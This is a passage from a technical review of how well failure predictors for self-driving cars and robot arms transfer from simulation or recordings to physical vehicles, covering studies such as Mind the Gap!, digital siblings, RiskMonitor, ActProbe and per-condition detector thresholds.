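Adversarial patterns had the opposite effect from corruptions. They made Chauffeur leave the track on 8 of 12 simulated laps but on none of the physical ones. Epoch failed on all 12 simulated laps and 10 physical ones, and DAVE-2 failed on every lap in both settings. Stocco and colleagues think the patterns work better on the simulator's clean, predictable images. They conclude that simulation alone is enough for testing this kind of attack, because it overestimates failures rather than missing them. But an error-trained predictor would learn from these simulated laps to predict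 failures that the physical car doesn't have.

### Predicting physical failures from simulated uncertainty

The simulated outcome alone predicts the physical outcome fairly well. When the simulated car failed, the physical car also failed roughly nine times out of ten. The physical outcome is harder to predict when the simulated car completed its lap, because the physical car failed in 25 of those 86 settings.

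Stocco and colleagues tried to identify these 25 in advance. They averaged each policy's uncertainty over the simulated lap and selected for physical testing the settings whose average was above the median.

| Uncertainty in simulation | Physical car failed | Physical car completed the lap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (selected) | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Below the median (not selected) | 4 | 40 | 44 |
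| Total | 25 | 61 | 86 |

The selection included 21 of the 25 failures, or 84 per cent. A random choice of 42 settings would include about 12. Half of the selected settings led to a failure, compared with 29 per cent of all 86. The other 21 were false selections, which made up 34 per cent of the laps that the physical car completed.

The method missed 4 of the 25 failures, or 16 per cent. The study reports a miss rate of only 5 per cent because it divides those 4 by all 86 settings, including 61 that had no failure. All four missed failures were of the serious kind, in which the car left the track for good. There were 21 of those, so the method missed 19 per cent of them.

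With only 25 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall runs from about 65 to 94 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2, for which the method caught 14 of 16 failures. It caught 6 of 8 for Chauffeur, where random selection would do at least as well about one time in nine. Epoch had only one failure, which the method caught. (The counts also don't quite match the study's table of outcomes, which lists 88 completed simulated laps with corruptions alone.)

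A simpler explanation is also possible. Stronger corruptions probably raise both a network's uncertainty and its chance of failure, so selecting the settings with the highest corruption level might work about as well, without measuring uncertainty. Stocco and colleagues don't report this comparison. They did try the car's lateral position in simulation and found that it didn't help.

This experiment predicts the result of a whole lap before the physical car drives it. The method averages uncertainty over each simulated lap and compares that average with those of other simulated laps. It raises no alarm during a lap, so there is no lead time to calculate. The experiment is evidence that uncertainty in simulation can rank conditions by how dangerous they are for a physical car, but it does not show whether uncertainty can also rank the moments within a drive. The method never applies the simulator's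 threshold to uncertainty measured on the physical car, and the higher uncertainty on ordinary physical laps is a reason to doubt that the threshold would transfer.

### Two simulators can disagree with each other

*Mind the Gap!* used one simulator, built to match one car. Another simulator might have given different predictions. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* by connecting the same software to PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators for the car industry. The software, PeVi, warns the driver when a pedestrian is in danger of being hit.

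In each simulation, a car drove along a straight road while one pedestrian crossed from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and found 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of those in PreScan and 236 of those in Pro-SiVIC, so the results from the two simulators seemed to agree.

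Borg and colleagues then ran each situation in the other simulator. Of the 236 missed detections found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 per cent) happened again in PreScan. But of the 229 found in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) happened again in Pro-SiVIC.

Differences in movement explain part of this. In both directions, about 125 of the 400 situations stopped being dangerous because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough. Among the situations that stayed dangerous, PeVi's detections changed only when PreScan situations ran in Pro-SiVIC, where it detected 45 pedestrians that it had missed before and missed 38 that it had detected. PeVi was identical in both simulators, so the detection changes probably come from how the simulators model sensors and pedestrians, or from how PeVi responds to those models.

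These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary traffic, because the search looked for extreme situations in which a small change can reverse the result. But failure predictors have to work in those situations too. In both simulators, however, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every situation where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. A broad rule like this may transfer better than predictions about individual cases.

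### Combining two simulators

Agreement between two simulators might be better evidence than a result from one. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested this with "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators used together to predict failures on a third platform. The siblings were BeamNG and Udacity, which calculate the car's physics differently.

The researchers generated thousands of roads and ran the same driving policy on each one in both simulators. They grouped the roads by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve. For each group, they calculated how often the policy left its lane in each simulator and multiplied the two rates. If the policy fails on 80 per cent of a group's roads in BeamNG and 50 per cent in Udacity, the group scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it never fails in one simulator, the score is 0, so the siblings predict a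 failure only when the policy fails in both.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for predicting which groups contain failures on the third platform. "Translated" means CycleGAN first made the simulated images look like photographs.

| Policy | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
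| Epoch | Simulated | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combination did better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. It averaged 0.597, a modest gain over BeamNG alone at 0.583 and a larger one over Udacity alone at 0.500. The stronger argument for digital siblings is that an engineer usually doesn't know in advance which simulator is better, and the combination did better than the weaker one in all six cases.

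The third platform in this study was the Donkey Car's digital twin, not a physical car. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin by citing the finding in *Mind the Gap!* that steering angles have the same distribution in simulation and in the physical world. But *Mind the Gap!* also found that lateral position did not match, and lateral position determines whether a car leaves its lane. Digital siblings may therefore predict the twin's failures better than they predict the physical car's.

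The correlation between the combined failure rates and the twin's own rates was lower with translated images (0.42 to 0.46) than with simulated ones (0.57 to 0.71). The more realistic appearance may not be the only cause of the drop, because the translated images required separately trained policies.

### The same software in a simulator and on the floor

*Mind the Gap!* used separate networks for the simulated and physical cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead ran the same driving software on a physical Donkey Car, on its simulated twin, and in two set-ups that combined real and simulated elements. In the first, the physical car moved around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

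They tested a camera policy based on DAVE-2 and trained on real images, and a modular system that used a depth sensor to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. On an easy course, neither system failed in any set-up. The table shows the share of runs that failed on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room.

| System and course | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Physical car, real sensors |
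|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera policy, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera policy, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation overestimated some failure risks and underestimated others. On the harder course, it made the camera policy look hopeless and the modular system look perfect. In the new room, it made the camera policy look safe, but the physical car failed every time.

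The simulated car also moved incorrectly. With the same throttle commands it travelled about 30 per cent too far, and the radius of its left turns was about 45 per cent too small. But these errors don't seem to be the main cause of the wrong outcomes, because the camera policy still failed on all five runs when the physical car drove using simulated images. The modular system's failures came from perception too. It completed all eight runs in both the simulated and the physical world when its planner had the exact positions of the obstacles. Stocco likewise names perception, rather than the car's movement, as the main source of failure.

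A simulator with these errors would be a poor source of training data for an error-trained predictor. On the harder course, recordings of the modular system would contain no failures to learn from, although the physical car failed half the time. Recordings of the camera policy would contain only failures that the physical car doesn't have. A novelty-based predictor trained on real images would probably treat every simulated image as unfamiliar, so its false-alarm rate in the simulator would be a poor guide to its rate on the physical car.

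Mixed reality matched the physical car's failure count in every case, although each case had only three to eight runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using it to test monitoring tools, because a physical car can then drive towards a virtual obstacle. This would let researchers measure recall on real images without real crashes, but they would still need a physical car and a system to track its position.

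### Tests with a full-size car

The newest measurements come from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026), which reports tests of a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. The study compared the physical car with recorded data rather than with a simulator. This still matters for failure prediction because Hecker and colleagues and Advani and colleagues tested their predictors on recordings. *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), an earlier replication study by a group that included Stocco and Tonella, used a small physical car to examine how single-image tests relate to driving tests.

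The Passat carried two driving systems, a camera policy similar to DAVE-2 and a modular system that used LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The researchers altered recorded camera images and laser scans in 72 ways and measured how much each system's output changed. They then altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h, using only the alterations that ran fast enough.

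For the camera policy, steering error on recordings had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. For the LiDAR system, the share of lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate. Both correlations are moderate, and neither measure reliably identified the worst alterations. None of the five alterations with the largest steering errors on recordings were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. For LiDAR, two of the five alterations with the largest shares of lost detections were also among the five with the highest failure rates.

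Individual cases show how far apart the two kinds of test can be:

| Alteration | Effect on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Average squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest level |
| Blur as if through rough glass | Average squared steering error 0.23 | Steered too sharply and failed at three levels |
| Fewer LiDAR points overall | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest level |
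| Random noise around other vehicles in the LiDAR data | 94% of detections kept | Collided at all three levels |

Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles sometimes disappeared from the LiDAR system's view for a few frames. These gaps hardly change the average number of detections, but a gap at the wrong moment can leave the planner without a usable path. A failure predictor that predicts average errors well on recordings could miss such gaps, so its score on a dataset may not hold for a moving car.

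The camera policy completed all three runs in normal conditions, but failed on 11 of 12 runs with real disturbances (mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare or a wet road). After further training on artificially altered images, it completed all 12. Artificial corruptions can therefore help a policy handle real ones, even if they don't show exactly which conditions will cause a failure. The study didn't include a failure predictor, so it is still unknown whether they can help one too.

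### What a small car can show about road traffic

A Donkey Car is faster for its size than it sounds. If lengths and speeds were multiplied by 16, the track in *Mind the Gap!* would be 176 metres long and about 8 metres wide, and the car's top speed would be 80 km/h. But tyres, suspension and weight don't scale as simply, so the small car's handling errors are little help in predicting those of a full-size car.

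The main lesson about perception probably applies to full-size cars too, because their camera policies also learn from images that a simulator can only approximate. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, but of a different magnitude, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

In other ways, an empty track makes prediction easier than it would be on a road. The simulator in *Mind the Gap!* copied one small room, while a city simulator has to cover streets that nobody has modelled so exactly. There was also no traffic, so the experiment left out the disagreements about movement that changed almost a third of the results when Borg and colleagues switched simulators. The researchers added the same digital fog and blur to the simulated and real images. This controlled the comparison but left out the difference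 between simulated and real fog, which would matter for any predictor trained on bad weather in a simulator.

The short track also makes it hard to test an alarm while the car is driving. At top speed, the car finishes a lap in about eight seconds. A warning three seconds before a failure would have to come more than four metres ahead, which is over a third of a lap, and the bend that causes the failure might not yet be in view. On the Passat's street, three seconds at 20 km/h is about 17 metres out of 450. Full-size recordings are therefore better for measuring lead time, and researchers could replay failures like the 11 in real mud, rain, glare and wet conditions to a simulator-built predictor without driving again. Such a replay is a fair test up to the first alarm, because the predictor would not have affected the car before then.

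## Does a predictor that reads the driving policy's own signals degrade along with the policy?

A predictor that takes its input from the driving policy shares some of the policy's blind spots. In the most detailed test, collisions with objects the policy had missed still scored higher than most safe moments. But many of these scores were too low to trigger an alarm, and for one policy the alarm caught hardly any such collisions. There is less evidence about new settings, because most studies either retrain the predictor for each setting or test it in only one.

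In a simulated crash described by Xiong and colleagues, the planner UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car. Their predictor, RiskMonitor, reads UniAD's internal description of the surrounding road users, which did not include the bus. RiskMonitor predicted no collision, and the car crashed a few steps later. A predictor that reads the camera image directly, such as SelfOracle, does not depend on the policy's description of road users.

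### Traces of a missed object

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) observes that when a detector misses a traffic sign, parts of its internal feature maps usually still respond, often at the sign's location. It trains a second network to examine those parts and decide whether the detector has missed a sign there.

How much of a trace remains probably depends on where the detector lost the object. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain something, then adjust each region's box and assign it a class, and finally delete duplicate boxes. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) distinguish five ways to miss an object in *What's in the Black Box?*:

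- The detector never proposes a region that fits the object.
- It proposes a good region, but then moves the box off the object.
- It assigns the object to the wrong class.
- It labels the object as background.
- It finds the object, but deletes the correct box in favour of a badly placed one with higher confidence.

In the last case, a predictor that reads the earlier stages could still find the object, but in the first, only the feature maps could contain a trace of it. Miller and colleagues found that the mix of causes differs significantly between standard benchmark images and images collected by robots. A predictor that learned to recognise one kind of trace may therefore encounter another in a new setting.

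Keser and Knoll measured how much a detector's internal features help a monitor predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in a frame. Their baseline monitor used only the detector's confidence scores. On KITTI, internal features raised the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.842 for one detector and from 0.854 to 0.912 for another. On the more varied BDD, the gains were much smaller, from 0.701 to 0.716 and from 0.798 to 0.805.

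### Two versions of RiskMonitor

Planners such as UniAD represent each road user as a vector called a motion token and the car's own plan as a planning token, then decode these tokens into predicted paths. RiskMonitor reads the tokens without changing the planner, and learns to predict whether the planned path will come within one metre of a road user in the next three seconds. The car in the nuScenes recordings does not follow the plan, so a "collision" there means that the planned path comes too close to a road user's recorded position.

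The November 2026 revision of the paper compares two versions. RiskMonitor-T reads only the tokens. It compares the planning token with all the motion tokens and produces a summary vector z. RiskMonitor-G also reads the decoded predictions as geometry, for example the distance between each road user's predicted position and the car's planned position at every half-second step. It gives each road user a separate score, rₐ, and adds the highest one to the overall score:

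risk = σ( f(z) + max rₐ )

Here f is a small network and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The formula takes the highest score because a single road user can cause a collision.

Xiong and colleagues trained both versions on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested them on 150 others, with four planners. The AUROC was 0.824 to 0.876 for RiskMonitor-T and 0.903 to 0.908 for RiskMonitor-G. Even RiskMonitor-G would raise many false alarms on the road. It detected only 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, depending on the planner, and 71 to 84 per cent at one every 30 seconds.

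### Collisions with objects the planner missed

Between 10.6 and 20.7 per cent of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. Xiong and colleagues compared these collisions with those involving detected objects. The table gives recall at the threshold where 10 per cent of all safe frames raise an alarm.

| Planner | Collisions with missed objects | AUROC of T, missed / detected | Recall of T, missed / detected | Recall of G, missed / detected |
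|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 40 (10.6%) | 0.831 / 0.827 | 12.5% / 56.9% | 17.5% / 78.8% |
| VAD | 96 (20.7%) | 0.818 / 0.861 | 42.7% / 56.7% | 75.0% / 69.8% |
| GenAD | 58 (12.7%) | 0.857 / 0.878 | 48.3% / 65.8% | 63.8% / 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 58 (13.0%) | 0.893 / 0.886 | 51.7% / 64.5% | 77.6% / 72.9% |

RiskMonitor-T ranked the two kinds of collision about equally well, but for every planner it caught fewer of the collisions with missed objects. With UniAD it caught 5 of these 40 collisions, while random alarms at the same false-alarm rate would have caught about 4.

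For UniAD, the AUROC of 0.831 is compatible with the low recall. On average, a collision with a missed object scored higher than 83 per cent of safe frames, but it triggered an alarm only if it scored higher than 90 per cent of them. Most of these collisions seem to have scored above ordinary driving but below the alarm threshold.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the tokens carry some information about objects the planner did not detect, noting that UniAD still attends to road users that its tracker has missed. The ranking might also have a simpler explanation, which is that the score partly reflects the plan itself, such as driving fast through dense traffic. That would rank many collisions above quiet moments even if the tokens held no trace of the missed object. A network that read only UniAD's planning token, with no tokens for other road users, had an overall AUROC of 0.810, which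 is not significantly different from RiskMonitor-T's 0.824.

RiskMonitor-G did much better with VAD and SparseDrive, where it caught missed objects at least as often as detected ones. This may be because the planners handle uncertain objects differently. VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive give RiskMonitor their 100 most confident candidate objects, however low the confidence, while UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks. The study counts an object as missed if no detection with a confidence of at least 0.2 lies within two metres of it, so the first three planners could still pass a "missed" object to the predictor as a low-confidence or misplaced candidate.

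The test leaves out the most extreme perception failure, in which UniAD misses every vehicle. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames because UniAD was not tracking any vehicle in them, so RiskMonitor had nothing to score. In their simulator tests, RiskMonitor never raises an alarm when UniAD tracks nothing. Many of the excluded frames probably show empty roads, but RiskMonitor would also raise no alarm if UniAD missed every vehicle on a busy street.

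A predictor could get worse along with the policy if the policy fails to detect more of the objects it hits. With UniAD, RiskMonitor-G caught 78.8 per cent of collisions with detected objects and 17.5 per cent of those with missed objects. If one collision in ten involves a missed object, overall recall is about 73 per cent. If the car moves to a darker or less familiar place where half of collisions involve a missed object, recall falls to about 48 per cent, even if the predictor catches each kind of collision at the same rate as before.

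### From real recordings to a rendered simulator

Xiong and colleagues also ran UniAD in NeuroNCAP, which renders camera images from 14 nuScenes scenes and adds a road user that the car is likely to hit. Here the planner steers the car. Three of the predictors they tested have no trained parts of their own, so they are the same in both settings:

- Monte Carlo dropout runs UniAD's planning stage four times with random parts switched off, and measures how far apart the planned paths end.
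- The overlap rule checks whether the planned path comes within a metre of the path UniAD predicts for another road user.
- The probability model treats each road user's possible paths as a set of bell curves and calculates the chance that one of them meets the car.

The table gives the AUROC of each, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictor | nuScenes recordings | NeuroNCAP simulator | Retrained for the simulator? |
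|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 (0.589–0.687) | 0.504 (0.405–0.626) | No |
| Overlap rule | 0.786 (0.726–0.842) | 0.798 (0.699–0.886) | No |
| Probability model | 0.760 (0.696–0.818) | 0.782 (0.722–0.862) | No |
| Planning token only | 0.810 (0.762–0.852) | 0.641 (0.411–0.792) | Yes |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 (0.777–0.864) | 0.776 (0.625–0.877) | Yes |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 (0.859–0.940) | 0.872 (0.808–0.929) | Yes |

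Dropout's performance fell to the level of guessing, while the two geometric methods stayed about the same. The fall is probably real, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Dropout was already weak on nuScenes, perhaps because it measures how stable the car's plan is, and a stable plan can still lead into another car. The level of dropout uncertainty can also shift between settings, as it did on the physical Donkey Car.

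Retraining several copies of the planner didn't solve this problem. On nuScenes, the spread of the endpoints planned by five copies of UniAD had an AUROC of only 0.599. When each copy applied the overlap rule and the copies voted, the AUROC was 0.815. Grewal and colleagues found that disagreement between copies predicted failures well in the Udacity simulator, but the car was alone on the track there. A collision depends on other road users, and all five copies may misjudge them in the same way.

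The overlap rule has an advantage because this study uses the same rule to define a collision. If UniAD predicted every road user's position perfectly, the rule would make almost no mistakes. Its steady AUROC therefore suggests that UniAD's predictions were about as useful in the rendered images as in the real ones. However, the rule can't detect a collision if none of UniAD's predicted paths overlaps the plan. On nuScenes, 39 to 55 per cent of collisions, depending on the planner, scored zero for this reason.

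The comparison can't show how much of any change comes from the rendering, because the two settings differ in much more than the images. Plans led to a collision in 8.1 per cent of the nuScenes samples and 50.4 per cent of the NeuroNCAP samples, and the simulator's scenarios are all dangerous by design.

RiskMonitor's results don't show transfer, because Xiong and colleagues retrained it on simulator data. They divided the 14 scenes into five groups and tested only on scenes left out of training. The results show that the method can work in both nuScenes and NeuroNCAP. The paper doesn't report running the nuScenes version unchanged in NeuroNCAP, which would test whether a trained predictor carries over.

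### Braking when the alarm goes off

In another test, an alarm made the simulated car brake to a stop. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | No alarm | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
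| Average | 63.9 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The overlap rule barely helped against oncoming vehicles, while the token-only version helped most, possibly because the tokens contain early signs of danger that UniAD's predicted paths do not. But RiskMonitor-T also had a higher false-alarm rate than RiskMonitor-G in four of the five validation groups, so it may have helped just by braking earlier and more often. These scenarios include no ordinary driving, so they cannot show the downsides of unnecessary braking.

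### Tokens that differ from drive to drive

A predictor trained on a planner's tokens may also have trouble on new drives because the tokens change. Xiong and colleagues examined this with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional plot. On nuScenes, UniAD's planning tokens formed two clusters that mixed training and test frames, and a larger cluster of mainly training frames. Test frames on which RiskMonitor-T raised false alarms filled a hole in the larger cluster. In NeuroNCAP, the training and test tokens hardly overlapped.

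They interpret this as a large shift between drives but don't measure it numerically. Distances on a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the plots show that tokens differ between drives but not by how much. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two samples, has helped with unfamiliar data elsewhere but did not help here. Removing it from RiskMonitor-T, together with slightly changing which road users the predictor reads, changed the AUROC by only 0.004.

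For each group of simulator scenes, Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false-alarm rate. The chosen threshold ranged from 0.39 to 0.73 for RiskMonitor-T and from 0.40 to 0.76 for RiskMonitor-G. They trained a separate copy of each monitor for each group, which explains part of the variation. Still, a threshold that works well for some scenes may work poorly for others, even with the same planner and simulator.

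A predictor that measures how unusual the policy's internal features are may miss such shifts. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on a single kind of data learns to discard the information that distinguishes that kind of data from others. For example, a policy trained in one city may not learn features that identify the city. In the limiting case of their proof, the features contain no information about the setting, so the predictor would not register a new city as unusual.

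UniAD's tokens evidently don't reach that limit, since they differ visibly between drives. But a difference is useful only if the predictor measures the right features. Li and colleagues point out that only a few features separate new data from familiar data, and that an engineer usually can't tell which ones without examples of the new data.

Advani and colleagues found that novelty in a policy's features can be a poor predictor of its failures. For the planner VAD, they scored how unusual the internal features were and tested whether high scores marked bad plans. The AUROC was 0.500 for features of the camera image and 0.526 for features of VAD's bird's-eye view. A predictor trained on errors reached 0.844 using VAD's planning features.

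### Do internal signals add anything?

Researchers often justify reading a policy's internal features by showing that these features predict failure. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested whether the features add anything to what is visible from outside the network. They trained one predictor on VAD's 512 planning features and another on 24 numbers that describe the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. They trained a third on both sets. The table gives the AUROC for different definitions of failure.

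| Failure | Internal features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

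Adding the internal features never produced a statistically clear improvement. The result was similar for LaneSegNet, the network that draws lane maps. The AUROC for predicting large map errors was 0.780 with internal features, 0.825 with the finished map, and 0.811 with both.

The planned path has an advantage in the first three rows, because those failures are defined by how far it strays from the human driver's path. The last two rows are a stricter test, since none of the 24 numbers describes other road users or the road boundary, but the internal features did no better there either.

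Some of the high scores come from recognising turns. The navigation command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On strongly curved paths, every predictor of heading errors performed close to chance.

RiskMonitor's results don't necessarily conflict with the audit, although Xiong and colleagues describe tokens and geometry as complementary. They tested the effect of adding geometry to the tokens, whereas Advani and colleagues tested the effect of adding internal features to visible information. Xiong and colleagues don't report a trained predictor that uses geometry without the tokens, so the tokens may contribute little to RiskMonitor-G.

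The two studies also differ in how well they could predict close passes. For VAD on nuScenes, RiskMonitor-T reached an AUROC of 0.851 in predicting which plans come within a metre of a road user, compared with 0.705 in the audit. The reason for the gap is unclear because the studies define the labels somewhat differently and use different networks.

The audit doesn't show which input would transfer better, because its training and test data come from the same datasets. Two inputs that contain much the same information in one setting can change differently in another. A new camera might alter all of VAD's internal features, while the car's speed and planned path would still be in metres and seconds. But if VAD fails to detect a stalled lorry at night, its planned path may look like ordinary driving, while its internal features may still contain some information about the lorry.

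The probe by Liang and colleagues kept its ranking on new routes, but they didn't test an output-based predictor on those routes. To settle the question, researchers would need to run both kinds of predictor, unchanged, in the same new setting.

### Evidence from robot arms

The closest tests are of similar predictors for robot arms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts in each visual condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

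They trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations during these covered-image attempts to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed attempts, it reached an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much the arm's actions changed when the image moved slightly reached 0.496, no better than guessing. But the classifier's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so 0.972 is weak evidence of how well it would work in new situations.

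When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same classifier's AUROC was only 0.689. This test still reused the tasks and starting positions, so a completely new setting might be harder. Their third change altered the image's colours but caused no failures, so it could not be used to test the classifier.

The classifier also raised many false alarms in normal conditions. It gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, with the threshold set so that about 5 per cent of steps in clean runs would exceed it.

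*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how well internal and external signals transfer. Robot policies often plan several movements ahead, then plan again before finishing them. ActProbe measures how much the new plan differs from the old one where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. The table compares its AUROC with that of SAFE-MLP, a predictor that reads the policy's internal features. Both predictors used only the first quarter of each attempt.

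| Policy and simulator | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |

SAFE-MLP and ActProbe had similar averages on familiar tasks, 0.765 and 0.760. On new tasks, SAFE-MLP's average fell to 0.648, while ActProbe's fell only to 0.738. Huang and colleagues suggest that internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small classifier learns details of the tasks it has seen.

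But ActProbe also receives a written description of the task, which may explain much of its advantage. In a separate test with GR00T across five groups of tasks, ActProbe's average AUROC was 0.768 with the description and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.657 for SAFE-MLP. The planned movements alone therefore transferred only slightly better than the internal features. These tests changed the task rather than the weather or the camera, so they are imperfect evidence about driving.

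Neither input worked well when Huang and colleagues moved the predictors from the simulator to a physical robot. They counted a prediction as correct if the predictor gave an alarm before a failure or none during a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 attempts and SAFE-MLP in 5, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing. The alarm thresholds were chosen in the simulator, which may partly explain the poor results.

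## Can a predictor be refitted to a new setting, and what does that cost?

An engineer can usually reduce false alarms to an acceptable level in a new setting with about a hundred independent samples of safe driving. Recorded failures are needed to teach the predictor to recognise new kinds of failure and to measure how many it catches. The evidence comes from simulated cars, object detectors and robot arms, so it is still uncertain how well refitting would work on real roads in a new city.

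The table lists four repairs from cheapest to dearest, with the causes of trouble that each can mend.

| Repair | Data needed from the target setting | Scores drift | Cue disappears or reverses | Policy fails in new ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Safe driving | Yes, if the drift is even | No | No |
| One threshold per condition | Safe driving in each condition | Yes, if even within each condition | No | No |
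| Retraining on safe driving | More safe driving | Yes, even if uneven | Partly | No |
| Retraining on failures | Failures and safe driving | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the kinds recorded |

Retraining on safe driving can only partly refit a predictor to a new setting. It can stop the predictor reacting to harmless traffic cones, but can't make it react to roadworks without cones. The remaining cause, a change in how often the policy fails, affects only precision. Raising the threshold usually increases precision again but lowers recall.

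### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, an engineer records the predictor's scores on drives that end safely and picks a value that few of those scores exceed. For SelfOracle, that means refitting the gamma curve that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues used. In the earlier example of a track with denser foliage, the new curve would raise the threshold from 0.065 to 0.081 and bring the false-alarm rate from 9.2 back to 1 per cent.

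Resetting the threshold can also make a predictor more sensitive. Liang and colleagues' old threshold was too strict for the policy VAD on new CARLA routes. A new one raised recall and increased the average lead time from 1.07 to 1.36 seconds, but it also produced more false alarms.

A car could reset its own threshold continuously, but only if it leaves out the drives that went wrong. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested this with predictors for robot arms. After each successful attempt, their rule changes the threshold τ as follows:

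new τ = τ + 0.05 · (a − 0.1)

where a is 1 if the attempt raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. One false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so it settles where about one success in ten raises an alarm.

When they applied the same rule after failures too, the threshold rose until only about one attempt in ten raised an alarm, although far more than one in ten failed. The share of failures flagged dropped from 94 to 29 per cent. A car that reset its threshold using all its recent driving would also set it too high, especially when its policy was failing most.

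### One threshold for each kind of weather

A single new threshold doesn't help much if scores drift differently in fog and at night. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, November 2026) tested separate thresholds for each condition. It used an object detector rather than a failure predictor, so a miss here is an object the detector fails to report, and a false alarm is a reported box that matches no object.

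The detector, YOLOv8x, gives each box a confidence score and reports the boxes above a threshold. Taylor and colleagues left the detector unchanged and allowed it to miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average. For each condition, they chose the highest threshold that satisfies

n / (n + 1) · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

where n is the number of labelled images and R is the average share of objects missed in them. The formula demands a safety margin that grows as images become scarcer. With 128 foggy images, R can be at most 19.4 per cent, but with ten it can be at most 12 per cent.

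The experiment used 889 real images from the DAWN dataset (256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow) and 8,090 from BDD100K, grouped by weather and time of day. For each condition, thresholds were repeatedly chosen on half the images and tested on the other half.

| Test images | Objects missed, shared threshold | Objects missed, own threshold | False alarms per image, own threshold |
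|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | 25.1% | about 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 across the four DAWN conditions |
| BDD100K, night | 28–36% | about 20% | 43 to 117 |

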